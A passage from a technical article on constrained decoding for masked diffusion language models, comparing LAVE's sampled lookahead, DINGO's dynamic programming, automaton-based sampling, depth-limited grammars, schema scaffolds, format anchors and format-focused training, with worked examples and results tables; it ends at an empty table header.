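The gaps in the study were also short. When every token has an independent 20% chance of becoming a mask, the average hole is 1.25 tokens long, and four holes in five are single masks. Real holes can be much longer. At the start of a block, the model may fill the twentieth position while the nineteen before it are blank, and a sample must then guess nineteen neighbouring tokens from separate distributions. (In one respect the study was harder than real decoding, because it scattered masks over the whole prefix, whereas block-wise decoding confines them to the last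 32 positions.)

The study and LAVE may also differ in which tokens the distributions reflect. In the study, the forward pass took all the fixed tokens into account. As Zhang and colleagues describe LAVE, the samples come from the same pass as the proposal, so the distributions do not yet reflect the proposed token. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing method, describes LAVE as running additional forward passes for the lookahead. Those passes could remove the mismatch, but they would add computation, whereas sampling from the existing pass adds almost none.

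Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not a formal guarantee. A weak model, a complicated grammar or a hard problem may require more samples. They see this as affecting efficiency rather than reliability, because a small N never causes a bad token to be accepted. Even so, at the rates in the study, 256 separate tests would wrongly reject about five proposals for Dream and seven for LLaDA.

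### Why valid tokens are sometimes refused

LAVE accepts a token only after finding a valid filling, which proves that the output can still be completed. It rejects a token after ten sampled fillings fail, so it cannot distinguish a hole that has no valid filling from one whose valid fillings are rare under the model's distributions. Jin and Han's exact check proves its rejections as well, though it treats holes as having any length.

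A small calculation shows how much depends on the model. Let s be the probability that a randomly drawn filling parses. If the decoder draws N fillings independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. For a completable output, that is the chance of a false rejection:

| Share of fillings that parse (s) | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
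| 10% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 66.9% |

LAVE's actual false-rejection rates should be slightly lower, since it never tests the same filling twice. Ten samples will almost always include a valid filling when a third of all fillings parse, but rarely when only one in a hundred does. In that case, the decoder would need about 300 samples to reduce the chance of a false rejection to 5%.

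The share s can be small even when the model gives probability only to tokens that appear in valid fillings, because it predicts each position separately. In the loop header `for (int i = 0; i < n; _ _)`, both `i++` and `++i` are valid. If the model gives them equal probability, it assigns 50% to `i` and 50% to `++` at each position. Half of the samples will then read `i i` or `++ ++`, and neither parses. With one such pair, ten independent samples almost always include one that parses, but the shares multiply across pairs. With three undecided pairs in the prefix, only one sample in eight parses on average, and all ten fail 26% of the time. With five pairs, all ten fail 73% of the time.

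A false rejection discards a valid token that the model proposed, which shifts what the model writes but does not make the output invalid. According to Cao and colleagues' formula, if the model proposes token u with probability q(u) and the search finds a witness for it with probability a(u), then u's share of accepted tokens is proportional to q(u)a(u). Suppose the model proposes one valid token 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the search finds a witness for the first only half the time but always finds one for the second. The second token then makes up 57% of accepted tokens.

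This shift is not always harmful. Cao and colleagues give the example of a grammar that allows only `aa` and `bb`, with a model that gives `a` a probability of 90% and `b` 10% at both positions. Weighting whole strings by their probability gives `aa` a share of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. A decoder that fills one position and accepts anything completable writes `aa` only 90% of the time, because the second letter must match the first. If LAVE fills the second position first and tests it with a single sample for the hole before it, it accepts a proposed `a` with probability 0.9 and a proposed `b` with probability 0.1. Among accepted tokens, `a` then has the same 98.8% share as under whole-string weighting. With ten independent samples the share drops to about 93%, and with more it approaches 90%. A sparse search therefore favours tokens that fit the model's other predictions, while a thorough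 one accepts every completable token equally. The sparse search also rejects more proposals and needs recovery more often.

Zhang and colleagues consider the practical effect of false rejections negligible, since LAVE improved both syntactic validity and functional correctness in their experiments. This suggests only indirectly that the gains outweigh the losses. Measuring the losses would require applying an exact check, one that also counts the masks, to the same partial outputs.

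### What verification and recovery each contribute

To separate the two parts of the method, Zhang and colleagues ran LAVE without the recovery step. In that version, the decoder gave up on the grammar after five consecutive rejections and let the model finish without constraints. The figures give syntactic validity on JSON extraction and C++ functions:

| Model and task | No constraint | Verification only | Verification and recovery |
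|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, JSON | 85.4% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Dream, JSON | 86.8% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| LLaDA, C++ | 74.2% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
| Dream, C++ | 76.2% | 92.7% | 96.0% |

Verification brings most of the improvement. Recovery then removes more than 80% of the remaining errors on JSON, but on C++ it removes only about a third for LLaDA and under half for Dream, probably because it cannot repair the kind of error that is left. Zhang and colleagues inspected the invalid outputs of the full method and found that every one had reached its maximum length, typically because the model kept repeating itself, for example with spaces or line breaks. Each repetition left the text completable in principle, so the test did not reject it.

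The method tolerates a wide range of settings. With Dream on JSON, validity stayed above 97% as τ rose from 3 to 30. Larger values of N generally helped, but running time first fell and then rose, because extra samples take time while fewer false rejections save it. The number of denoising steps had a much larger effect. LAVE reached 99.0% validity with 128 steps, 91.7% with 32 and 76.3% with 16. Unconstrained Dream reached 7.8% with 16 steps, so the constraint still raised validity substantially, but it could not fully make up for the model having to fill 16 positions at a time.

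Cao and colleagues tested LAVE independently on newer models, using their own optimised version. They ran it on 2,495 tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that requires the model to write correctly structured requests to a program. When the fields had to appear in a fixed order, this version finished 99.4% of the cases with LLaDA2.2, a recent successor to LLaDA, and 91.1% with DiffusionGemma. Every finished output satisfied the schema, and the failures were cases where it ran out of time or attempts. LLaDA2.2 works on blocks of 32 tokens and DiffusionGemma on blocks of 256, so a lookahead sample for DiffusionGemma may have to guess many more tokens at once. Block size may not fully explain the difference in completion rates, because the two models also differ in other ways.

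Allowing the fields in any order made the search easier. Failures during decoding fell from 8.9% to 0.6% of all cases for DiffusionGemma and from 0.6% to 0.1% for LLaDA2.2, although about 3% of the schemas then failed in preparation, before decoding began. Cao and colleagues attribute the easier search to the broader grammar, which accepts more of the model's proposals and so reduces resampling.

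## Choosing all positions together under a finite automaton

LAVE needs several samples because it draws the token for each mask separately. In the loop header `for (int i = 0; i < n; _ _)`, half of its samples are the invalid `i i` or `++ ++`. A decoder that chose both tokens together would write only `i++` or `++i`, so its first attempt would always be valid. Choosing tokens together is practical when a finite automaton can describe the target language.

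*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) finds the most probable valid string at each denoising step. Dang and Ermon's automaton sampler instead draws a valid string at random, with probability proportional to its probability under the model. Both calculations are exact, so neither method has to reject proposals and try again.

### Two tokens that clash

Dang and Ermon use real numbers to illustrate the problem. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, but a model that fills the two positions separately may put a decimal point in both and write `..`, which is not a number.

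With probabilities attached, the example shows how different decoders behave. Suppose two masks remain, and the model considers only a point and the digit 1. It gives the point a probability of 0.6 at the first position and 0.7 at the second. The probability of each string is the product of its two tokens' probabilities:

| String | Probability | Valid? | Share among valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
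| `..` | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | no | |
| `1.` | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | yes | 0.483 |
| `.1` | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | yes | 0.310 |
| `11` | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | yes | 0.207 |

Taking the best token at each position gives `..`, the most probable string of the four and the only invalid one.

Masking forbidden tokens from left to right gives a valid string, but not the most probable one. The decoder chooses the point first, because a number can start with a point and the point has a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for `1`. It must then write `1`, which produces `.1` with a probability of 0.18, while `1.` has a probability of 0.28. Using the point at the first position prevents the decoder from using it at the second, where its probability is higher. Suresh and colleagues use this kind of decoder, which they call Greedy Constrained, as a baseline for DINGO.

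The last column of the table gives the model's distribution restricted to valid strings. Each string's share is its probability divided by 0.58, the total probability of the valid strings. DINGO always returns the string with the largest share, `1.`, while the sampler returns each string with probability equal to its share.

With two positions and two tokens, a program can simply list the strings, but a real block has far too many.

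### Why an automaton makes the choice manageable

The following automaton accepts numbers with at least one digit and at most one point. For simplicity, 1 is the only digit:

| State | What the automaton has read | After `.` | After `1` | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | nothing | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | a point only | dead | 3 | no |
| 2 | digits only | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | digits and a point | dead | 3 | yes |

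The strings `1.` and `.1` both lead to state 3. Any continuation that is valid after one is also valid after the other, so the decoder doesn't need to distinguish them. It can keep one number for each combination of position and state instead of tracking every string. That number is a maximum in DINGO and a sum in the automaton sampler.

The automaton reads one character at a time, but the model writes tokens, which may contain several characters. Before decoding, Suresh and colleagues therefore convert the automaton into one that has the same states but takes one step per token. For every state and every token in the vocabulary, they run the original automaton over the token's characters and record the state where it ends. For example, if the automaton above also had transitions for the digit 5, the token `.5` would lead from state 2 to state 3 in one step.

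### DINGO's search for the best string

DINGO uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Its main table, W, holds the highest probability of any string of i tokens that leads from the start to state q. At the beginning, W is 1 for the start state and 0 for all others. Each later entry follows from the previous position:

W[i, q] = max { W[i−1, q′] × Pᵢ(t) : token t leads from state q′ to state q }

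Here Pᵢ(t) is the model's probability for token t at position i. A second table stores the previous state and the token that gave each maximum. In the example, the first table looks like this:

| After position | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 (`.`) | 0.40 (`1`) | |
| 2 | | 0.12 (`11`) | 0.28 (`1.`) |

Two strings reach state 3 at the second position. `.1` goes through state 1 and has probability 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, while `1.` goes through state 2 and has probability 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. DINGO keeps `1.` and discards `.1`, because any continuation would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

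At the end of the block, DINGO picks the best entry, here 0.28 in state 3, and traces the string backwards. The second table shows that the last step left state 2 with the token `.`, and the step before it left state 0 with the token `1`. Reversing these tokens gives `1.`. The procedure is related to the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers have long used to decode noisy signals.

DINGO can end in any live state, meaning one from which an accepting state can be reached. Later blocks can then continue the text, but the output can also end unfinished. If the example had only its first position, DINGO would write just a decimal point, which can start a number but is not a complete one.

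### Masks that stay masks

DINGO first uses the model's own scoring rule to choose which positions a denoising step leaves masked. At those positions, it gives the mask symbol a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0. It also adds mask transitions from each state to every state that a single token can reach from it. The search can therefore pass through a mask without lowering the path's probability, but it must treat each mask as exactly one token.

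Suppose the decoder fills only the second position of the example, where the model is more confident. The mask at the first position leads to states 1 and 2, both with a value of 1. A point at the second position is impossible from state 1 but has a value of 0.7 from state 2, so DINGO writes `_ .`. In the next step, only a 1 fits the first position, which gives `1.`.

If the decoder fills the first position instead, DINGO chooses the point, because 0.6 is more than 0.4 and the mask that follows counts as 1 in both cases. The output can then only become `.1`. DINGO accounts for which tokens could fill a remaining mask, but not for the probabilities the model assigns them. It finds the best choice for the positions filled in one step, but the finished text still depends on the order in which positions are filled.

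### What Suresh and colleagues prove

The DINGO paper proves two theorems about a block of d tokens. By the correctness theorem, if the language has at least one completable prefix of d tokens, the masks in DINGO's output can always be replaced, one token per mask, so that the block is a completable prefix. The proof also assumes that the model gives at least one such prefix nonzero probability, which is normally true of a neural network's output.

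The optimality theorem states that no valid string with masks in the same places has a higher probability under the model's current predictions than the string DINGO returns. The proof is by induction over the positions in the block. If W holds the best probability for every state at position i, then the best string that reaches a given state at position i + 1 must be a best string to some state at position i plus one more token, and DINGO tries all these combinations.

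Suresh and colleagues call the method distribution-preserving, but the theorem guarantees only that it returns the most probable valid string. In the example, DINGO returns `1.` every time, although that string has 48.3% of the probability among valid strings. This is fine for a user who wants the single best answer, but not for one who wants varied outputs.

DINGO's result is also optimal only within each block. In block-wise decoding, the search starts from the state where the previous block ended and cannot revise earlier choices. If each position in the example were its own block and the predictions stayed the same, DINGO would choose `.` first and end with `.1`, as left-to-right masking does. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

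For a block of d tokens, an automaton with |Q| states and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the algorithm takes O(d · |Q| · (|Q| + |V|)) time. The maths experiments used 16-token blocks and a 40-state automaton, so each block takes about 81 million elementary operations with LLaDA's vocabulary. Nearly all of these go into finding the most probable token that connects each pair of states, which the decoder can do for all positions in parallel. It has to fill only the table W from left to right, which takes about 26,000 operations.

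### Sampling a valid string

Dang and Ermon would ideally sample from everything the model could write over the whole denoising process, restricted to valid outputs, but an exact solution is intractable. They restrict each step instead, although exact steps do not in general add up to an exact process, as Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026), in *Twist, Don't Tilt*, prove. For an output of L tokens and a set C of valid strings, each step draws a complete string x with probability

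P(x | C) ∝ P₁(x₁) × P₂(x₂) × … × P_L(x_L) if x is in C, and 0 otherwise.

The decoder then keeps only some of the tokens. As in LAVE, the discarded tokens show that the remaining holes can be filled with exactly as many tokens as there are masks. But here the sampler always produces such a filling if one exists.

To draw from this distribution, Dang and Ermon treat the automaton as a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for sequences in which each visible symbol depends on a hidden variable. Here, the hidden variable at each position is the transition the automaton takes there, and each transition allows a certain set of tokens. Each transition after the first must begin in the state where the previous one ends. The first transition must leave the start state, and the last must reach an accepting state.

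Combining the model's predictions with this chain gives another chain, because the model predicts each position separately. Its probabilities only change the weight of each token at its own position and add no links between positions. Exact calculation on a chain takes little compute.

The weights at one position no longer add up to one, but the decoder must not rescale them separately at each position, because that would amount to left-to-right masking. In the example, it would give `.1` a probability of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.310. The sampler has to take later positions into account before it chooses the first token.

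It does this with a backward pass. For each state s after position i, it computes a number βᵢ(s), called a backward message. This is the probability that tokens drawn separately for the remaining positions would lead from s to an accepting state:

- After the last position, β is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others.
- Before that, βᵢ₋₁(s) is the sum of Pᵢ(t) × βᵢ(s′) over all tokens t, where s′ is the state that t leads to from s.

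In the example, only the digit completes a number from state 1, so β₁(1) = 0.3. From state 2, either token does, so β₁(2) = 1. For the start state, the sum is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, which is the total probability of all valid strings.

The sampler can now draw the tokens from left to right. At the first position, the point has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the digit 1 has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives probabilities of 31.0% for the point and 69.0% for the 1. After a point, the second token has to be a 1. After a 1, it is a point with probability 70% and another 1 with probability 30%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two tokens in each string gives the shares in the first table, 0.310, 0.483 and 0.207. Replacing every sum in the backward pass with a maximum would make the method find the most probable string instead, which is why Dang and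 Ermon describe it as a generalisation of DINGO.

An earlier method, from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of chain with an autoregressive model, which makes no predictions for later positions until it has written the earlier ones. The simpler version of the method therefore records only whether an accepting state is reachable in the remaining number of tokens. Including probabilities requires training a separate hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A masked diffusion model predicts all positions in one forward pass, so the sampler doesn't need this extra model.

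### Choosing which positions to fill

The chain also gives the constrained probability of each token, which is the total share of the valid strings that contain it at a given position. The sampler computes it by combining the backward messages with forward ones, which hold the probability of reaching each state from the start. In the example, the constraint changes the picture considerably:

| Position and token | Model's probability | Constrained probability |
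|---|---|---|
| First, `.` | 0.600 | 0.310 |
| First, `1` | 0.400 | 0.690 |
| Second, `.` | 0.700 | 0.483 |
| Second, `1` | 0.300 | 0.517 |

The most probable token changes at both positions. The digit becomes more probable than the point at the first position because it does not restrict the second, whereas a point rules out another point.

These numbers can't replace the joint draw. Taking the token with the highest constrained probability at each position would give `11`, the least probable valid string. In other languages, the same shortcut could even give an invalid string, because it still treats the positions separately.

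Dang and Ermon use the constrained probabilities to decide which drawn tokens to keep. Suppose the sampler has drawn `1.`. The model's own probabilities are 0.4 for the digit in the first position and 0.7 for the point in the second, so LLaDA's rule would keep the point. The constraint changes these to 0.690 and 0.483, so the decoder keeps the digit instead. Dream's entropy rule also switches from the second position to the first. DINGO, by contrast, decides which positions to fill before it applies the constraint. In Dang and Ermon's tests, constrained scores improved accuracy most where the unconstrained model did badly.

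### From a chain to a tree

The backward pass and the drawing of tokens must both go through the positions one at a time. An output of 256 tokens therefore requires 256 small calculations in sequence in each direction, at every denoising step. Graphics processors are inefficient at this because starting a small calculation can take longer than doing it.

Dang and Ermon therefore rearrange the chain into a tree. For each position, they build a matrix whose entry for states s and s′ is the total probability of all tokens that lead from s to s′. Multiplying the matrices of two neighbouring positions gives the weights for moving from one state to another across both positions. Multiplying these products in pairs covers four positions, then eight, and so on. A sequence of 256 tokens needs eight rounds, and all multiplications within a round can run in parallel.

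The sampler then works from the top of the tree to the bottom:

1. It draws the automaton's state at the two ends of the text.
2. It draws the state in the middle, given the states at the ends.
3. The left and right halves are now independent of each other, so it treats both in the same way at the same time.
4. When it knows the states on both sides of every position, it draws all the tokens at once.

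In the two-token example, the text ends in state 3 with probability 0.46 / 0.58 = 79.3%, because both `1.` and `.1` lead there. Given this ending, the middle state is 2 with probability 0.28 / 0.46 = 60.9%, in which case the string must be `1.`. The product of the two probabilities is again 48.3%. Dang and Ermon prove by induction that the tree always gives the same distribution as the chain.

The tree reduces the number of sequential steps from O(L) to O(log L), but it takes more arithmetic. The chain multiplies a matrix by a vector at each position, which takes about |S|² operations for an automaton with |S| states. The tree multiplies whole matrices, which takes about |S|³. With 385 states, that is 57 million operations instead of 148,000. The tree is still faster on a modern graphics processor. In one test, Dang and Ermon compared the two versions on a DFA, and the tree cut the extra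 running time from 114% to 4%. With the automata they use for SQL, the database query language, the tree would need almost 9,000 times as much of this arithmetic as the chain, so it may not be faster there.

### How large the automata become

All of these costs depend on the size of the automaton. Dang and Ermon report the number of states for each of their tasks:

| Task | Type | Median number of states | Largest |
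|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku, format only | DFA | 21 | 21 |
| Countdown puzzle | DFA | 47 | 77 |
| Maths with symbolic expressions | DFA | 56 | 56 |
| Function calls in JSON (Berkeley, live set) | DFA | 385 | 2,459 |
| SQL queries | NFA | 8,796 | 19,509 |

They estimate that function calls need about 1,000 states and SQL about 10,000. The function-call figure describes a large case rather than a typical one, since only about one in twenty of the JSON automata in the table has more than 1,000 states. Suresh and colleagues used smaller automata, with an average of 169 states for JSON and a maximum of 455.

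The Sudoku automaton is small because it checks so little. It requires a grid of four rows with four digits each, and it keeps the digits that the puzzle provides. It doesn't check that each row, column and box contains every digit once, which Dang and Ermon say would take an exponentially larger DFA. (A 4×4 grid has only 288 solutions, so an automaton could list them all in a few thousand states, but that would leave the model with little to solve.)

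Constraints that link distant parts of a text can require very large DFAs. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function with optional arguments x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a call is valid if it includes at least one matching pair, such as x₃ and y₃. After reading the x arguments, a DFA must be in a different state for each possible set of them. There are 1,024 sets for n = 10 and more than a million for n = 20. An NFA can check each pair in a separate branch, so its size grows only linearly with n.

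For their SQL grammar, Dang and colleagues needed 7,999 states for a character-level NFA and 57,263 for the equivalent DFA. When they converted the automata to read tokens, the NFA grew to 31,858 states, and constructing the DFA ran out of memory.

The automaton sampler accepts NFAs, but its results are then no longer exact, because several paths in an NFA may accept the same string and the sampler counts the string once for each path. Suppose an NFA for the two-token example had two paths for `11` and one for each of the others. The weight of `11` would double from 0.12 to 0.24, and its share would rise from 20.7% to 34.3%. Every output would still be valid, but the sampler would favour strings with more paths. Dang and colleagues can correct for this in their autoregressive method by reweighting the samples afterwards. The diffusion sampler has no such correction, and Dang and Ermon describe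 its distribution for NFAs as a soft proxy for the right one.

### Limiting the depth of nesting

No finite automaton can match brackets to unlimited depth, so neither method can fully enforce the syntax of JSON or C++. Suresh and colleagues believe that dynamic programming could be extended to richer languages. A standard parser for context-free grammars keeps a table with an entry for every stretch of text. In principle, these entries could hold probabilities, but the running time would grow with the cube of the text's length.

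The alternative is to limit the depth. If at most m structures can be open at once, the parser's stack can take only a finite number of forms, and each form can become one state of a finite automaton. With k types of bracket, the number of possible stacks is

1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ

because a stack of depth i has i entries with k possibilities each. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, study exactly this language and give the growth as O(kᵐ⁺¹). The numbers rise quickly once there is more than one type:

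| Types of bracket | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 63 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 40 | 364 | 88,573 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 111,111 | about 11 billion |

An NFA doesn't help here, because it too must distinguish every sequence of m opening brackets and therefore needs at least kᵐ states.

With a single type of bracket, each extra level of nesting adds only one state, which helps to explain why the automaton that Suresh and colleagues use for maths has just 40 states. Its regular expression, which fills most of a page, allows nested parentheses by repeating the pattern for a bracketed expression inside itself a fixed number of times.

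For a programming language, k is much larger than the number of bracket types. After a closing brace, the parser has to track whether it has just left a loop, a function or a list of values, and what the surrounding rule requires next. Nederhof, in *Practical Experiments with Regular Approximation of Context-free Languages*, builds automata whose states record this as a list of the places in the grammar's rules where the parser must still return. The number of such lists depends on how many constructs can contain one another, and it can grow exponentially with the size of the grammar as well as with the depth. *Approximating Context-Free Grammars with a Finite-State Calculus* describes a grammar with n + 1 short rules for which the method it studies produces an automaton with 3ⁿ states, or 59,049 states for 10 nested constructs.

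Only self-embedding rules need a depth limit. A grammar is self-embedding if some nonterminal can produce a string that contains the same nonterminal with text on both sides, as the bracket rule `S → ( S )` does. Nederhof proves that a grammar without self-embedding describes a regular language. A rule for comma-separated lists, such as `L → x , L`, repeats only at the end, so an automaton can handle lists of any length with a loop.

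Approximations differ in how they handle text nested beyond the limit. The regular expression for maths rejects anything nested more deeply than its pattern allows, even if it is correct, so the model can never write it. An automaton this strict for a programming language would block some valid programs. Nederhof's automata instead drop the oldest entry when the list becomes too long. They accept every text that the grammar allows, but also some that it does not, so a decoder using them would let some deeply nested errors through. In the most extreme version, which keeps no list at all, the automaton for `S → ( S )` and `S →` nothing accepts any number of opening brackets followed by any number of closing ones.

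## Avoiding the problem: fixed order, fixed templates and training

Checking a text with holes requires a search through a grammar, repeated parsing or a large automaton. A decoder can avoid this by leaving no holes behind. The simplest way is to fill the masks strictly from left to right, so that an ordinary parser can check each token.

### Filling from left to right

Zhang and colleagues built such a decoder as a baseline for LAVE and called it forced-sequential constrained decoding. An Earley parser determines which tokens may come next, as it would for an autoregressive model. The table shows syntactic validity as a percentage, first without constraints and then with the forced order. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training, and DiffuCoder is a diffusion model for code.

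| Model | JSON | C++ | Java | Go | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 85.4 → 94.9 | 74.2 → 66.3 | 72.0 → 78.7 | 72.0 → 81.7 | 66.0 → 75.7 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 86.0 → 96.0 | 78.2 → 73.8 | 78.1 → 78.1 | 55.5 → 77.4 | 62.3 → 78.3 |
| Dream | 86.8 → 96.8 | 76.2 → 83.1 | 69.5 → 84.8 | 64.6 → 78.4 | 74.0 → 93.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 89.9 → 96.9 | 79.9 → 93.8 | 82.3 → 91.5 | 78.7 → 92.1 | 70.1 → 96.0 |

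Validity rose in 17 of the 20 cases and fell in two, both C++ with a LLaDA model. On JSON, the forced order did slightly better than the intersection method with all four models. LAVE did better than the forced order in every case, but by only 2 to 5 percentage points on JSON. An ordinary parser therefore works well for simple formats. On most tasks, however, the forced order took longer than unconstrained decoding.

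Even if the parser has approved every token, an output can be invalid because it reaches the length limit before it is complete. In one example, Dream repeated the same `if` statement until it reached the 256-token limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the forced order, which they believe disrupts the way diffusion models generate text and makes their predictions worse.

That explanation fits LLaDA better than the other models. DiffuCoder is also a diffusion model, yet its C++ validity rose by 14 points, matching the intersection method. Dream gained 7 points on C++ despite the repetition. The models' training may matter more. Dream started as an autoregressive model, so writing from left to right should suit it better than it suits LLaDA, which learned from scratch to fill in masks in any order. Repetition also accounts for LAVE's remaining errors, so it is not specific to the forced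 order.

Repeated attempts give clearer evidence that the forced order hurts LLaDA. Without constraints, LLaDA produced a valid C++ program for 74.2% of the problems in a single attempt, and for 95.6% in at least one of ten attempts. With the forced order, ten attempts raised the figure only from 66.3% to 66.7%, so the decoder failed on almost the same third of the problems every time. Dream's unconstrained outputs vary much less (76.2% for one attempt, 81.1% for ten), so the forced order had less variety to remove.

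Some newer models can switch entirely to left-to-right generation. DiffusionGemma started as the autoregressive model Gemma 4, and the DiffusionGemma team at Google DeepMind reports that it can still generate text autoregressively. It scores higher in that mode on most benchmarks, including HumanEval (98.2% against 94.5%). An ordinary parser should then work unchanged, but speed, the main reason to use a diffusion model, drops from about 1,500 tokens a second to about 200.

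### Writing the format in advance

If the user knows the structure of the output, the decoder can write the fixed parts before the model starts and leave masks only for the content:

`{"name": "_ _ _", "birth_date": "_ _ _"}`

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this schema scaffolding in *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*. They had LLaDA-1.5 extract the same seven fields about a person from each short biography. Without a scaffold, 34.6% of the outputs were valid JSON with 8 denoising steps and 86.9% with 32. Their best scaffold reached 99.4% with 8 steps. Showing the model the template only in the prompt gave 47.5%, so most of the gain came from fixing the tokens in the output.

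Deciding how many masks to give each value is difficult. When a gap was too long, LLaDA-1.5 tended to fill the surplus with invented details. With a plain scaffold and 8 steps, 46.5% of the fields contained information that the biography did not support, compared with 40.4% without a scaffold. Xiong and colleagues reduced this to 34.0% by telling the model to write `null` when it had no information for a field. Even then, most of the values were wrong, although almost every output was valid JSON. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 13.0%.

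Xiong and colleagues also state a theorem that fixing a given share of the text in advance reduces the expected error at the remaining masks by at least that share. Their proof assumes that the fixed tokens are informative enough to have this effect, but the extra invented details under the plain scaffold suggest that they sometimes aren't.

Diffusion models also often fail to end a section where they should. Barbour and Zhan (2026), in *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, used 50 prompts to request reports with fixed headings and an end marker. A diffusion model with 8 billion parameters wrote the end marker in 26% of cases, against 56% for an autoregressive model from the same family. The diffusion model did somewhat better on the headings (66% against 56%), a difference of only five reports.

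Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Infilling Anchors for Format-Constrained Generation in Diffusion Large Language Models*, address both the length of the gaps and the missing end markers. An anchor is a piece of fixed text, such as the tag that opens or closes the model's reasoning. Their method writes the opening anchors first and then asks the model where each closing anchor belongs:

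1. The decoder starts with a short row of masks, divides it into one block for the reasoning and one for the answer, and puts an opening anchor at the start of each.
2. It runs the model once and looks in the first block for the closing anchor, or part of it. A confidence of about 5% to 6.5% is enough.
3. If it finds none, it adds four masks to the block and runs the model again, up to a maximum of 512 tokens.
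4. Once it finds one, it takes the leftmost match, cuts off the rest of the block and writes the full closing anchor there.
5. It turns everything between the two anchors back into masks and fills them by ordinary denoising. Then it does the same for the answer, which can now draw on the finished reasoning.

Most correctly formatted outputs needed 30 to 85 extensions of the reasoning block, or roughly 120 to 340 additional masks. On GSM8K, the method took about two and a half times as long as ordinary decoding. On the harder MATH problems, it was slightly faster because it avoided unnecessarily long outputs.

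Han and colleagues compared it with Dream's base model, which received the format only as an instruction, and with anchors at fixed positions. All figures are percentages:

| Method | GSM8K, correct format | GSM8K, correct answer | MATH, correct format | MATH, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| Fixed anchors | 58.8 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 21.5 |
| Dynamic anchors | 72.6 | 46.8 | 76.8 | 20.1 |

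Estimating the length clearly helps. With fixed anchors, which cut off the reasoning or left too much room for it, the model lost most of its correct answers on GSM8K. But the dynamic version's accuracy on GSM8K was still 22 percentage points lower than that of the same model without a template, and more than a quarter of its outputs still had the wrong format.

Outputs can have formatting errors even when the anchors are in place. Han and colleagues found that nearly all outputs kept all four anchors, so most of the errors must lie in the text around them. In a separate test on 10,000 biographies, 79.8% of outputs were valid JSON with dynamic anchors, compared with 0.01% with fixed anchors. Xiong and colleagues' scaffolds did far better on the same collection of biographies, but with a different model and template, so small details of the set-up seem to matter a great deal.

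A template guarantees only the text that it fixes. In the example above, that means both field names, their order and the brace at each end. But if the model writes a quotation mark in the middle of a plain text value, the string ends early and the file is invalid. The decoder could prevent this by forbidding every token in such values that contains a quotation mark, a backslash or a line break. It can check each position separately, so no search is necessary. Numbers and dates need a small automaton, and a value that can contain lists or objects still needs a grammar.

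A template also requires the user to know the structure in advance. It works for a form with seven fields, but not for a list of unknown length or a C++ function, where choosing the structure is most of the task.

### Training for the format

Another option is to train the model until it rarely makes mistakes. Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026), in *DACA-GRPO*, did this for LLaDA with reinforcement learning. The standard procedure generates a group of answers to each prompt, scores them and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer with score r receives the weight

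A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean score in the group and σ the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets this same weight, even though some denoising steps settle the structure of the text and others fill in trivial details.

Monsefi and colleagues change each token's weight from A to A(1 + λδ). Here δ measures how much the denoising step that produced the token raises the model's average log-probability for the tokens that later fill the remaining masks, rescaled so that different steps are comparable, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. A brace that makes the rest of an object predictable therefore counts for more than a token that changes nothing. They also estimate an answer's probability more accurately by hiding a fraction of its tokens at a time instead of all at once.

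On a set of moderately complex JSON schemas, the best earlier training method reached 72.6% schema adherence, and the two changes raised this to 78.5%. More than a fifth of the outputs still broke the schema, which is too many for a program that has to read every output. Training can still be combined with checking, because a model that proposes more valid tokens leaves the decoder fewer to reject.

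### Holes that can grow

Much of the trouble with templates comes from fixing the number of masks, but training can also let that number vary. *DreamOn* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds two special symbols to the vocabulary of existing diffusion models. When the model predicts the "expand" symbol at a masked position, the decoder replaces that mask with two masks. When it predicts "delete", the decoder removes the mask.

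Wu and colleagues taught the model these symbols by altering ordinary training texts. They merged some neighbouring tokens into a single "expand" symbol and added extra "delete" symbols, then masked the symbols for the model to predict. Training took about five hours on eight GPUs, with about 110,000 Python examples.

They tested the result on programs with a missing piece, starting with different numbers of masks. The table shows the percentage of completed programs that passed their tests. In the last column, the number of masks matched the length of the missing code.

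| Model and gap | 4 masks | 16 masks | 64 masks | True length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
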